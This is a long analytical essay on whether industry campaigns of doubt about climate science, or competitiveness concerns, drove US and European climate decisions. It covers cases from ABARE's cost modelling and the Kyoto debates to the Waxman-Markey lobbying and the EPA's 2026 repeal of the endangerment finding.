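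Drilled (2026), a climate news outlet, obtained documents from Australia's national archives that show more about how ABARE presented costs and harms. ABARE wrote in a 1991 paper that nobody knew the cost of greenhouse emissions "with any certainty". In 1994, around the time the government began discussing a carbon tax, ABARE announced that cutting agricultural emissions could cost farmers A$652 million. It based the announcement on a reworked version of a study for the Meat Research Corporation, whose programme manager had written that the corporation did not fund research to "shoot industry in the foot". ABARE's published version did not mention the corporation.

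The environment department complained that people too often took such results as predictions of what would happen. It also questioned ABARE's view that solar power would contribute little. ABARE then cited a study suggesting that renewables might supply about 10% of Australia's electricity by 2019, but they supplied 21% that year.

Brian Fisher, who ran ABARE, told Drilled that he had wanted to build a model that included climate damage, but neither the government nor industry would pay for more than a prototype. He said the government's main concern before Kyoto was what a uniform target would cost Australia, and that ABARE had helped the negotiations by arguing for different targets for different countries. The same percentage cut can cost a coal-dependent economy more than others. But to judge whether a target is worth accepting, a government also needs an estimate of the climate damage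 it would avoid.

How large the cost seemed also depended on how people described it. According to the Australia Institute, ABARE's results implied that cutting emissions would delay the doubling of Australian incomes by two months, from around January 2025 to around March 2025. That delay is equivalent to losing well under 1% of income.

The American and Australian modellers knew each other's work. In 1996 Fisher and Montgomery both spoke at an oil-industry symposium in Paris, according to an earlier report by Drilled. Lobbyists from the Global Climate Coalition and government ministers were in the audience.

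### The NERA study and the Paris Agreement

Bernstein and Montgomery later worked at NERA Economic Consulting. In March 2017 they and several colleagues published a study of greenhouse gas regulation and US industry for the American Council for Capital Formation, a business lobbying group that had campaigned against Kyoto. That June, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Franta noted that year in Project Syndicate that Trump had cited NERA for the claim that the agreement could eliminate 2.7 million US jobs by 2025. Trump also spoke of 6.5 million lost jobs and $7,000 in lost household income by 2040. Bernstein gave Franta the interview about his regrets three months after the announcement.

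Even if the job figures were right, they measured the harm from particular policies that the modellers had assumed, not from belonging to the Paris Agreement. Each country in the agreement chooses its own target and how to meet it, so a president who thought those policies too expensive could have chosen cheaper ones, or a weaker target, and stayed in.

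## How did doubt and competitiveness enter the decisions on the Kyoto Protocol?

The Global Climate Coalition (GCC) argued almost from the start that the science was uncertain, that limits on emissions would cost too much and that other countries had to act too. Over the next twelve years, US officials accepted different combinations of these arguments. Many expressed doubt about the science, but they said they refused Kyoto mainly because it would harm the economy and exempted developing countries.

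### Three arguments from 1989 to 1993

In July 1989, a month after its founding, the GCC released a study of a proposal in Congress to cut carbon emissions by 20% by 2000. The study predicted that the cuts would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Two weeks later Ross Stevens of the chemical company DuPont testified to Congress for the coalition. He said the evidence of harm from warming was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, and that unilateral US action would be counterproductive. In September 1990 Jerry Jasinowski of the National Association of Manufacturers testified against mandatory cuts. He cited uncertain science and economic damage, and said any global agreement should include developing countries. According to Brulle, these three points became the coalition's core arguments.

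In the decision rule, uncertain science lowers the expected benefit of limiting emissions, economic damage raises the direct cost, and an exemption for rivals raises the loss relative to them. An official who rejected one of these arguments could still refuse limits because of another.

During the talks on the 1992 climate convention, the GCC asked for voluntary measures and said that cutting emissions could cost up to 2.4% of national output. At the Rio conference it handed out a video claiming that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry. It also told reporters that developing countries should cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle says the coalition made this demand to rule out binding cuts, because it knew developing countries would refuse. His source for the demand is a book by Jeremy Leggett, who campaigned for Greenpeace at the talks.

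The GCC urged the Senate to approve the convention, which contained no binding cuts. But the US government had itself insisted on leaving them out, so the coalition might have got a convention without binding cuts even if it hadn't asked for one.

President Clinton's 1993 climate plan is harder to explain that way, since his administration was less friendly to the industry. The GCC hired the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison and testified to Congress four times that year. The plan relied entirely on voluntary measures, and the coalition claimed a "pivotal role" in that result. Harrison's firm also took credit, in a document that Climate Files reproduces as *One pager from E. Bruce Harrison’s PR company, undated*. Both claims are weak evidence of influence, because the coalition was reporting to its parent organisation and the firm was advertising its services.

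### The Berlin Mandate and the 1995 communications plan

During 1994, Clinton's officials came to think voluntary measures were not enough. In Berlin in April 1995, governments agreed to negotiate binding limits for developed countries and exempted developing countries from new commitments. The GCC had sent 25 people to oppose this agreement, known as the Berlin Mandate, and saw it as a disaster.

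In July Harrison's firm gave the coalition a plan for the rest of the year. The Global Climate Coalition's *Communications Program* (1995) had a budget of $630,000 over 15 months. Its donors included the American Petroleum Institute (API), Southern Company and trade associations for carmakers, railways, mining and electricity. One aim was to focus on the "continued uncertainty of the science". The plan also stressed "loss of jobs, higher energy costs, diminished competitiveness" and warned that the United States would lose sovereignty.

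The firm proposed to recruit business leaders in particular congressional districts, and an economist to put the coalition's case to the media as a third party. Grist quotes a complaint in the plan that international bodies were pressing ahead "regardless of economic costs and remaining scientific uncertainties". Doubt and competitiveness were therefore parts of one campaign, aimed at the same members of Congress.

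### The change of 1996

The attack on Chapter 8 of the IPCC's 1995 report failed to discredit the chapter's finding of a human influence on the climate. On 8 July 1996, executives of 98 oil, steel, car, mining and utility companies asked Clinton not to negotiate "premature agreements". A week later, his administration called for binding limits on emissions. Global Policy Forum attributes the decision largely to the IPCC's report.

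Developing countries were already exempt by then, so the competitiveness argument was no weaker than a year earlier. This strengthens the evidence that doubt about the science had been delaying the administration's support for limits.

The GCC kept lobbying and met senior officials at least ten times in 1996 and 1997, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Coalition Documents*, telling them there was "no need for rushing into any controls". Its *Impacts on Trade and Competitiveness from Proposed Greenhouse Gas Emission Restrictions* (1997) warned that limits would "cripple the nation's competitiveness". In the next sentence, it cited uncertainty about the effects of carbon emissions as a reason for "a more studied approach". The coalition was using doubt to argue that the competitive loss was not worth accepting.

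### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

In June 1997 Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, proposed a Senate resolution on the coming treaty. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) gave two grounds for refusing to sign:

- The agreement set new limits for developed countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
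- The agreement "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The preamble mentioned "significant job loss, trade disadvantages, increased energy and consumer costs". It contained no objection to the science, and it described the exemption of developing countries as "inconsistent with the need for global action on climate change", which assumes that such action was needed.

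The Senate adopted the resolution on 25 July by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution expressed only the "sense of the Senate", so it did not bind the president. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote, and 95 had now announced their conditions.

The GCC had testified against the treaty eight days earlier. William O'Keefe, who then led the coalition, said it met members of Congress every week. Brulle reports that the coalition worked with Byrd and Hagel to gather support, and that this contributed to the result.

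### What senators said about the science

Before the vote, 24 senators spoke or submitted statements. The table groups them by what they said about the science, as recorded in that day's Congressional Record (1997).

| Position | Senators |
|---|---|
| Questioned the science (10) | Craig, Enzi, Hagel, Inhofe, Kyl, Lott, Murkowski, Roberts, Shelby, Thomas |
| Accepted that there was a problem (9) | Baucus, Bingaman, Byrd, Chafee, Kerrey, Kerry, Lieberman, Murray, Wyden |
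| Argued mainly about jobs and fairness (5) | Abraham, Conrad, Ford, McConnell, Mikulski |

The ten who questioned the science were all Republicans, and eight of the nine who accepted it were Democrats. A few are hard to classify. Abraham, for example, asked for "sound science" but did not dispute any of the science.

Hagel, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, opened the debate by saying that the need for a treaty was "questionable, but the harm that it would cause is certain". He cited Patrick Michaels, Richard Lindzen and Fred Singer, whose views the GCC had promoted, and then gave cost estimates from Charles River Associates. He said that the benefits had to be real enough to justify the economic hardship. This is the reasoning that the claim about doubt predicts.

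Some of the doubts went well beyond the evidence. When Byrd introduced the resolution in June, Larry Craig of Idaho told the Senate there was agreement that any future human-caused warming would be "slight" (Congressional Record, 1997). However, the IPCC was projecting 1°C to 3.5°C of warming over the next century. John Kerry of Massachusetts pointed out in the July debate that the global average had varied by less than a degree in 10,000 years.

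Byrd disagreed with Hagel about the science. He thought humans were probably warming the planet and that this justified "taking some action and taking it now". But he objected that developing countries would remain free to pollute and would "siphon off American industries". Kerry told the Senate that "the science is not at issue in this resolution" and that the resolution was about negotiating tactics.

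John Chafee, a Republican from Rhode Island, also accepted that humans were changing the climate, despite the GCC's doubts, but he agreed with the coalition about competition with Europe. The European Union wanted to meet its target jointly, so that some members could increase their emissions if others made larger cuts. Chafee repeated the coalition's warning that Europe would "steal a competitive march" on the United States, which exported more than ten times as much to the EU as to China.

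That argument did not lead him to oppose a treaty. Chafee and Kerry wanted the treaty to let American companies trade emissions as well, and Byrd was open to the idea. Hagel said he would oppose emissions trading in any form.

Much of the evidence on competitiveness came from outside the fossil-fuel industry. The federal Argonne National Laboratory had studied six energy-intensive industries for the Energy Department and concluded that limits on developed countries alone would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to other countries. Frank Murkowski of Alaska cited its estimates that the chemical industry could lose 200,000 jobs and the steel industry 100,000, and that every US primary aluminium plant could close by 2010. Byrd described the laboratory's worst case as worrying. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, predicted the loss of 1.25 million to 1.5 million jobs.

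The Clinton administration had little to say in reply. It had been promising an economic analysis for more than a year, but the week before the vote it told Congress that its modelling had failed.

Senators who disagreed about the science voted the same way, so a senator did not have to doubt the science to support the resolution. Their aims also differed. Patty Murray of Washington wanted a treaty and thought the resolution would strengthen the US bargaining position. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would vote against ratification whatever happened. Byrd said he did not want to kill the treaty but would join in "stabbing it in the heart" if it exempted developing countries.

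Doubt might have mattered more in a vote on ratification. Byrd had explained that developing countries' commitments could be weaker than those of rich countries, and a senator worried about warming might have accepted modest promises from China. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who thought the science too unsettled for any binding limits, probably would not have. But most senators said nothing about the science that day, and the Senate never voted on the protocol.

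### "It's not global and it won't work"

In September 1997 the GCC and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty. That was more than the coalition's own recorded spending over its whole existence. The campaign, whose theme was "It's not global and it won't work", warned of higher petrol prices and economic damage. Grist describes an advertisement showing smiling children beside the words "Don't risk our economic future".

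The campaign combined the competitiveness argument with the futility argument. Its slogan did not depend on doubt about climate science. People can believe that warming is a problem and still complain that a treaty "won't work", so the campaign could appeal to voters who were worried about it.

O'Keefe thought the campaign had been very successful in mobilising the public against Kyoto, but he was judging his own side's work, and the campaign began after the Senate had set its conditions.

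That autumn the chief US negotiator, Tim Wirth, told a group of senators that developing countries were very unlikely to be part of the agreement, according to the Congressional Record. The protocol that governments adopted in December set no new limits for developing countries, so it failed the Senate's first condition even on Byrd's generous reading. Clinton's administration signed it anyway on 12 November 1998, according to the *Congressional Digest* (2005). At the climate conference in Buenos Aires that month, the administration also tried and failed to bring developing countries into emissions trading.

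The GCC tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998. According to a former coalition official whom Brulle interviewed, most members thought the Byrd-Hagel resolution and the Republican Senate majority would stop ratification, and "the appetite just wasn't there". This is better evidence than the coalition's boasts because it shows that most members wouldn't pay for more persuasion when they thought Kyoto would fail without it.

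Others in the industry were less relaxed. API's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998), which proposed making uncertainty about climate science conventional wisdom, begins by noting that the Clinton administration had agreed to Kyoto. Its drafters evidently thought that doubt about the science could still affect the treaty's fate.

### President Bush's letter

In March 2001 Hagel, Craig, Jesse Helms and Pat Roberts asked President George W. Bush for his views on Kyoto and on regulating carbon dioxide. His reply, which the White House published as *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), treated the two separately, although it is often quoted as if it gave one set of reasons for both.

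Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". These objections match the two conditions in the Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution, and he cited its 95-0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective. That overstated what the Senate had decided, because senators had voted on conditions for a treaty more than four months before the protocol existed, and some who voted yes wanted a treaty.

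Bush expressed doubt about the science later in the letter, after refusing to limit carbon dioxide from US power plants. He cited higher electricity prices, energy shortages in the West and the country's dependence on coal. He then said that caution was especially important because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge of the causes of, and solutions to" climate change. Doubt therefore reinforced an argument about cost, in support of a domestic decision.

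The Heritage Foundation's *Administration Speaks with Forked Tongue on Global Warming* (2002) wrongly presents that phrase as one of Bush's reasons for rejecting Kyoto. Bush restated his opposition on 29 March, and in the remarks quoted in edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*, he gave only the exemptions and the economic harm as reasons. He may still have had the science in mind, because a president who was unsure what caused warming would expect less benefit from any treaty.

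The IPCC's assessment earlier that year had already made the doubt about the causes of warming hard to justify. The White House asked the National Academies for a separate assessment, and their committee reported in June. It found that human activities were causing temperatures to rise and were probably responsible for most of the recent change, but it could not rule out a significant natural contribution. It also called projections of future warming tentative and said they might prove too high or too low.

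The administration did not reconsider Kyoto. In *Remarks on Global Climate Change* on 11 June, Bush (2001) called the protocol fatally flawed. His principles for an alternative included "measured" action as scientists learned more, continued economic growth and participation by developing countries. These three principles closely match the three arguments the GCC made in 1990.

In July, Under Secretary of State Paula Dobriansky told a climate conference in Bonn that Kyoto's targets had no scientific basis, and she also objected to the exemption of developing countries. Her claim about the targets expressed a different kind of doubt, a form of threshold uncertainty. A government can accept that humans are warming the planet and still say that nobody knows how far emissions must fall.

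In June 2002 the administration sent the United Nations a report that attributed climate change to human activities, but it still refused to join the protocol. By then it had publicly given up much of its doubt about the cause of warming, and its other objections to Kyoto were enough to keep it out.

### The June 2001 talking points

On 21 June 2001 Dobriansky was due to meet the GCC. Her talking points included the line "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". Brulle describes this as a meeting with White House staff, but Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting* identifies the briefing's author as Ken Brill, a State Department official.

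The line is the most direct official statement that the coalition influenced the decision, but it is limited evidence. Officials write talking points partly to please their guests, and this was one of several meetings that Dobriansky held with the fossil-fuel industry that year. The memo shows what Brill wanted her to say. It does not show how Bush had made up his mind, or whether the useful "input" was about science, cost or China.

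Some people were still trying to influence how the government handled the science. *Global Climate Science* (2001), a February memo in White House files, recommended changing who represented the United States at IPCC meetings, so that supporters of Clinton and Gore would have no part in decisions. It also raised the question of whether an IPCC report could be delayed for at least 45 days. The memo shows what its author wanted, but not that doubt caused the rejection of Kyoto a month later.

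### Did denial come first?

The GCC's first economic study came out before its first testimony about the science, and by September 1990 the coalition was using all three arguments together. This record does not fit a common account, in which industry began by denying the science and turned to economic arguments when denial stopped working. Brulle told Grist that although the coalition attacked the science, he thought it had talked "a lot more" about the economy and threats to the American way of life.

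As the common account says, the emphasis changed after the IPCC's 1995 report, and the case against Kyoto came to rest mainly on cost and on the exemption of developing countries. But opponents also continued to cast doubt on the science. Ten senators questioned it in 1997, the GCC promoted contrarian theories until at least 1999, and Bush questioned the science in 2001.

So doubt did not come before competitiveness arguments. It could still have made them more persuasive, because the decision rule combines the two regardless of which one a government hears first.

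### How much influence did the coalition have?

The GCC got the result it wanted in 1992 and 1993, in the Senate in 1997 and from Bush in 2001. It lost in Berlin in 1995, over the US negotiating position in 1996 and at Kyoto. Apart from the 1993 plan, it won when dealing with politicians who already had reasons to agree with it, and lost when it had to persuade Clinton's diplomats or foreign governments. A lobby that helps its allies more than it converts its opponents would have a record like this, but a lobby with no effect at all would also be on the winning side some of the time.

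Similar wording does not show that the GCC influenced senators either, because lobbyists choose arguments they expect politicians to like. Byrd represented coal miners and had seen jobs leave West Virginia, so he did not need the GCC to tell him that factories might move abroad. The coalition may have learned from senators like him which argument to use.

The speeches by Hagel and Chafee are stronger evidence, because they show senators using material from the GCC or from scientists it promoted. They don't show that either man would have voted differently without that material. If Hagel had never heard of Michaels or Singer, he could still have cited Argonne's study and the AFL-CIO's job figures.

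## Would governments have put competitiveness first without the doubt?

Nobody can rerun the decisions on Kyoto without the campaigns of doubt, so the evidence is indirect. Experiments have measured the effect of showing people climate misinformation, and two economists have estimated how much lobbying hurt a later US climate bill. Some governments have also put competitiveness first even though they accepted the science.

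### What misinformation does in experiments

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming. People who then read that 97% agreed raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. Those who instead saw a petition whose organisers claimed that more than 31,000 scientists rejected that view lowered their estimates by about 9 points. People who saw both ended up roughly where they started.

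A reporter in 1992 who heard the coalition's critics one day and the IPCC the next was in much the same position as this last group. Warning people about such tactics in advance preserved about a third of the gain from the 97% message, while explaining what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

People can learn that scientists agree about climate change without wanting their government to act. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the consensus message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The message corrected beliefs about scientists' agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it was more accurate than about 68% of those who had not. It shifted people's own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move the average reader past 52% to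 54% of the comparison group. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

Misinformation may do more harm than the consensus message does good. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, showed real examples of it to some of their 6,816 participants. The examples reduced belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, favourable feelings towards climate action by 0.33, and the ability to detect disinformation by 0.14. The researchers tried six ways of protecting people beforehand, and almost none helped.

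The examples attacked climate policies as well as climate science, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of doubt. They affected feelings about action twice as much as they affected belief, which suggests that the attacks on policy were partly responsible.

Support for policy is hard to move in either direction. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%.

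These effects are much smaller than the one in the earlier decision-rule example, where a campaign cut *p*, the estimated chance that restraint averts damage, from 0.8 to 0.4. That cut reversed the decision whenever the expected loss to rivals was between 20 and 60. A cut from 0.8 to 0.75 would reverse it only when the expected loss was between 55 and 60.

But the experiments probably understate the effect of the real campaigns. Participants saw the material once, while the public heard similar claims for decades. The comparison groups had also lived through those decades, so the experiments measure only the effect of one more exposure. None of the experiments included legislators, who hear from lobbyists in person. The experiments show that misinformation lowers belief, but they give little reason to think that a small change in belief would by itself change government policy.

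### Lobbying against the Waxman-Markey bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, usually called the Waxman-Markey bill after its sponsors, would have capped US emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

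Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how this lobbying changed the bill's chances. To work out which companies stood to gain or lose, they compared share prices with a prediction market in which traders bet on whether the bill would pass (emLab, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. This meant they did not have to rely on the companies' own statements, which might have been misleading (DeSmog, *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds*, 2019).

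Suppose a bill's chance of passing rises by 10 percentage points and a steelmaker's shares fall by 0.5% more than the rest of the market. If nothing else explains the fall, going from no chance of passing to certainty would reduce the company's value by about 5%.

Meng and Rode compared these estimates with federal lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, whether they expected to gain or lose. The expected winners spent more in total, but the expected losers' spending had more effect per dollar. Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model to calculate that the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing if nobody had lobbied, and that lobbying reduced this to 42%. They valued the lost 13 percentage points at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that passing the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

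Lobbying therefore raised the bill's chance of failure from 45% to 58%. The formula for the fraction of attributable risk, which climate scientists apply to heatwaves, gives 1 − 0.45/0.58, or about 22%. On these figures, lobbying helped to defeat the bill, but the bill could easily have failed without it.

The estimate does not separate the effect of doubt about climate science from that of other lobbying arguments. Lobbying records show what a company spent but not what its lobbyists argued, so a company that warned about steel jobs counts the same as one that questioned whether the planet was warming. Doubt could account for anything from none of the 13 points to all of them. The records also leave out advertising and think tanks, so any effect these had on public opinion since 1989 is already part of the 55%. The figures also depend on how accurate the model is and how well the traders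 understood the Senate.

Meng and Rode also concluded that Congress could improve such a bill's chances of passing by choosing more carefully which companies receive free permits. If they are right, a government can weaken opposition by compensating those who would lose out, without changing anyone's mind about the science.

### Europe's conditional carbon tax

The European Community, later part of the European Union, accepted early that warming was a danger. In October 1990 its environment and energy ministers agreed to return carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. In May 1992, just before the Rio conference, the European Commission proposed a tax to help meet this goal. It would have started at $3 a barrel of oil in 1993 and risen by a dollar a year to $10 in 2000. Half of the tax would have depended on a fuel's energy content and half on its carbon content.

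The Commission proposed that the tax take effect only if other industrialised countries, above all the United States and Japan, introduced a similar tax or measures that cost about as much. Even then, companies that used a lot of energy could ask for reductions. Carlo Ripa di Meana, the environment commissioner, stayed away from Rio in protest at the weakness of Europe's position.

The United States and Japan did not follow, and President Clinton's energy tax failed in Congress in 1993. In December 1994 European leaders gave up on a compulsory common tax and let each country decide for itself.

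The Commission would accept the tax only if competitors paid something similar. The evidence for warming was the same whether they did or not, so the condition shows unusually clearly the effect of losing business to rivals. European industry fought the tax mainly on competitiveness, an argument that didn't require the public to doubt the science.

The tax also faced other obstacles. Every member state had to agree to it, Britain objected to the Community having any say over taxes, and Spain and other poorer members wanted room for their emissions to grow. It might have failed even if the United States had acted.

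Doubt in the United States may still have affected the European decision. In 1992 the US government cited scientific uncertainty as its reason for refusing binding targets. If American campaigns made that position easier to hold, they also helped keep Europe's condition from being met, and so may have strengthened the competitiveness argument in Europe.

Ten years later, Europe faced the same competition and chose differently. When President George W. Bush withdrew from Kyoto in March 2001, European companies knew they would have to compete with American ones that had no national limit on emissions. The EU ratified the protocol anyway in May 2002 and opened a market in emission permits in 2005. It protected its industries by giving away almost all of the first permits.

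Europe's Kyoto target was easier to meet than an equivalent American one because the collapse of East German industry and Britain's switch from coal to gas had already reduced European emissions. Even so, the decision shows that a government convinced of the danger will sometimes accept limits when a major rival refuses them. Concerns about competitiveness affected the design of the European policy more than the decision to have one.

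### How the endangerment finding fell

In 2009, the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the public and that vehicle emissions contribute to the danger. Its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew that finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, effective 20 April 2026. This might seem to show that a government can drop limits without disputing the science.

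The agency changed its reasons between the proposal of August 2025 and the final rule.

| Reason | Proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Law: the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and Congress never clearly authorised more | Included | Kept |
| Futility: limits on US vehicles would barely affect the climate | Included | Kept, with new modelling |
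| Cost: the standards impose a very large burden | Included, with a claim that dearer new cars keep people from buying safer and cleaner ones | Kept as part of the futility argument, without the claim about new cars |
| Science: the evidence is too uncertain to support the 2009 finding | Included as an alternative | Not adopted |

The legal reasons take up much of the final rule. The agency argued that "air pollution" in the act does not cover gases that cause harm by building up worldwide. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

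*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a legal analysis from Harvard, objects that the Supreme Court rejected similar arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007. The EPA had refused in 2003 to regulate vehicle emissions, saying that it lacked the authority and also citing "complex and still evolving science". The court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the agency could decline to act only for reasons related to whether they contribute to climate change.

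The cost argument is less prominent in the rule than in the EPA's publicity. On its web page *Final Rule*, the agency says the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. But it stated in the rule that it had not relied on its economic analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), that analysis found a net benefit from the repeal in three of its four scenarios. The analysis did not count the health effects of other pollutants from vehicles. The agency's 2024 analyses counted them and found that the standards would bring a net benefit.

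### The futility argument

To show that the standards were futile, the EPA modelled a world in which US cars and trucks emitted no greenhouse gases. It estimated that in 2100 the planet would be 0.037°C cooler (range 0.024°C to 0.054°C) and the sea 1.4 centimetres lower than they would otherwise be. Halving the emissions would lower the temperature by 0.019°C. The agency called these effects trivial and noted that global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

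Comparing a lasting reduction of 0.037°C with natural year-to-year variation is misleading. Natural variations raise the temperature in some years and lower it in others, so they tend to cancel out over time. The reduction would lower the average, even if nobody could detect it in any single year.

The agency's model projects another 1.28°C of warming between 2027 and 2100. US vehicles account for about 3% of that. About 35 sources of the same size would cause all of it, and the operators of each could make the same argument.

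The EPA had anticipated this problem in 2009, when it calculated that US vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and argued that contributors "must do their part" even if their shares were small. Only four countries, including the United States itself, emitted more in total than American vehicles did. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2007, when it wrote that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time.

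In 2026 the agency took the opposite position. It contrasted greenhouse gases with pollutants such as soot, because American limits on soot protect Americans whatever other countries do. The agency was using the free-riding problem as a reason not to regulate. But even a country that considers only its own interests should cut some emissions, and a policy's small effect on the global temperature doesn't show whether the policy is worth its cost.

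The EPA's estimate also depends on mainstream science, because its climate model assumes that greenhouse gases warm the planet. The agency wrote that it was using such models without accepting their assumptions.

### Was the doubt really gone?

The EPA did not accept the science in the way the European Commission had. It wrote that its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the scientific analysis behind the 2009 finding, and that it was not adopting the scientific argument "at this time". It also said that no part of the rule relied on the Energy Department's 2025 report.

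The other arguments still contained some doubt. According to Kranz and colleagues, the agency said the links between emissions and harm were "too uncertain, conjectural, remote" to meet the legal test. In its futility argument, it called the costs of regulation "certain and immense" and the benefits "uncertain and de minimis", a legal term for trivial. Senator Hagel had drawn the same contrast in the Senate in 1997.

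The agency also had a reason to prefer a legal argument, whatever it thought of the science. If it had rescinded the finding on scientific grounds, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored it. If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover global warming, no administration can regulate these emissions under this part of the act until Congress changes the law. This explanation and one from Andrew Dessler, who helped organise scientists' critical review of the Energy Department's report, may both be true. Dessler thought the administration had left the report out because it couldn't defend it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*.

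The oil industry's position had changed too. The American Petroleum Institute, which hosted the 1998 plan to make uncertainty about climate science part of conventional wisdom, told the EPA that it believed the agency had authority to regulate greenhouse gases. The Eno Center for Transportation's *EPA Renounces Authority to Regulate Greenhouse Gases* adds that power companies had invested heavily in reducing emissions and did not necessarily welcome a change in their rules. The administration went further than some of the companies it might have been expected to please. Perhaps the doubt that industry once paid for now had political support that didn't depend on industry, but we can't tell from the rule where an official's views came from.

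The courts have not decided whether the repeal is lawful. Health and environmental groups sued on the day the EPA published it, and 24 states joined the challenge in March, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They wanted the EPA to redo its futility analysis, because the agency had replaced the analysis in its proposal with new modelling that the public had no chance to comment on. Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) quotes their motion, in which they say that the earlier analysis relied on a draft of the Energy Department's report.

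By mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). That site and Menton both support the repeal, and Menton suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029.

### Domestic winners and losers

Aklin and Mildenberger would explain these cases mainly by conflict inside each country. Coal companies, carmakers and their workers lose from limits on emissions, while other companies and much of the public gain. A government acts when the winners have more political power. In Aklin and Mildenberger's view, politicians who complain about foreign free-riders are often publicly justifying a decision that serves domestic interests.

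Their case rests on the finding that governments did not match one another's cuts or wait for a treaty that would punish free-riders. Sweden began taxing carbon in 1991, although most of its competitors had no such tax. In 1993 it cut the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of the general rate, which looks like a bargain with the domestic industries that stood to lose from the tax. The EU's decision to stay in the Kyoto Protocol without the United States also fits their view.

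Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that the theory of free-riding doesn't predict the patterns Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. In the simple model described earlier, a country makes the same modest cuts whatever others do. Under other assumptions, it cuts less when others cut more, because their cuts have already prevented some of the harm. A country that acts alone may therefore still be free-riding if it does less than would be best for the world.

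The two sides are partly explaining different things. Free-riding can explain why almost every country does too little, but it has trouble explaining why the EU and the United States diverged in 2001. Their economies were similar in size, so under the simple model they should have set similar carbon prices. Something else must explain the difference, such as America's larger fossil-fuel industry, the two-thirds majority that the Senate requires for treaties, or greater doubt about the science. Comparing the two can't separate the effects of these factors, because the United States had both more coal and oil and larger campaigns of doubt.

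Survey evidence gives Aklin and Mildenberger some support. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for making cuts in fossil-fuel use conditional on other countries' cuts. People were more willing to punish polluting countries with economic sanctions. If voters don't insist on matching cuts, the demand for them in American politics probably came from other groups, such as the industries and unions that expected to lose from cuts.

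If free-riding drives climate policy, doubt only makes a government's modest cuts smaller. If domestic conflict drives it, the losers from climate policy can use doubt to recruit people who would otherwise side with the winners. A coal company can't easily persuade a farmer to care about its profits, but it may persuade the farmer that the danger is exaggerated. The competitiveness argument can serve the same purpose, because it presents one industry's loss as a loss to the whole country.

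This makes it harder to say what would have happened without the doubt campaigns. Companies unable to spread doubt would still have had the money and motive to oppose limits. They might have spent more on advertisements about jobs and petrol prices, like those in the $13 million campaign of 1997. In that case, doubt mattered only as far as it convinced people whom the economic arguments would not have persuaded.

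### Necessary, helpful or incidental?

The answer differs by government and period. In the table, "incidental" means the government would probably have decided much the same without the campaigns.

| Decision | Judgement on manufactured doubt |
|---|---|
| European Community, carbon tax, 1992–94 | Incidental within Europe, though American doubt may have contributed |
| United States, climate convention, 1992 | Probably incidental |
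| United States, voluntary measures only, 1993–96 | May have helped to delay binding limits |
| United States, Senate's conditions for Kyoto, 1997 | Incidental |
| United States, withdrawal from Kyoto, 2001 | May have helped, but probably not much |
| United States, Waxman-Markey bill, 2009–10 | Probably helped |
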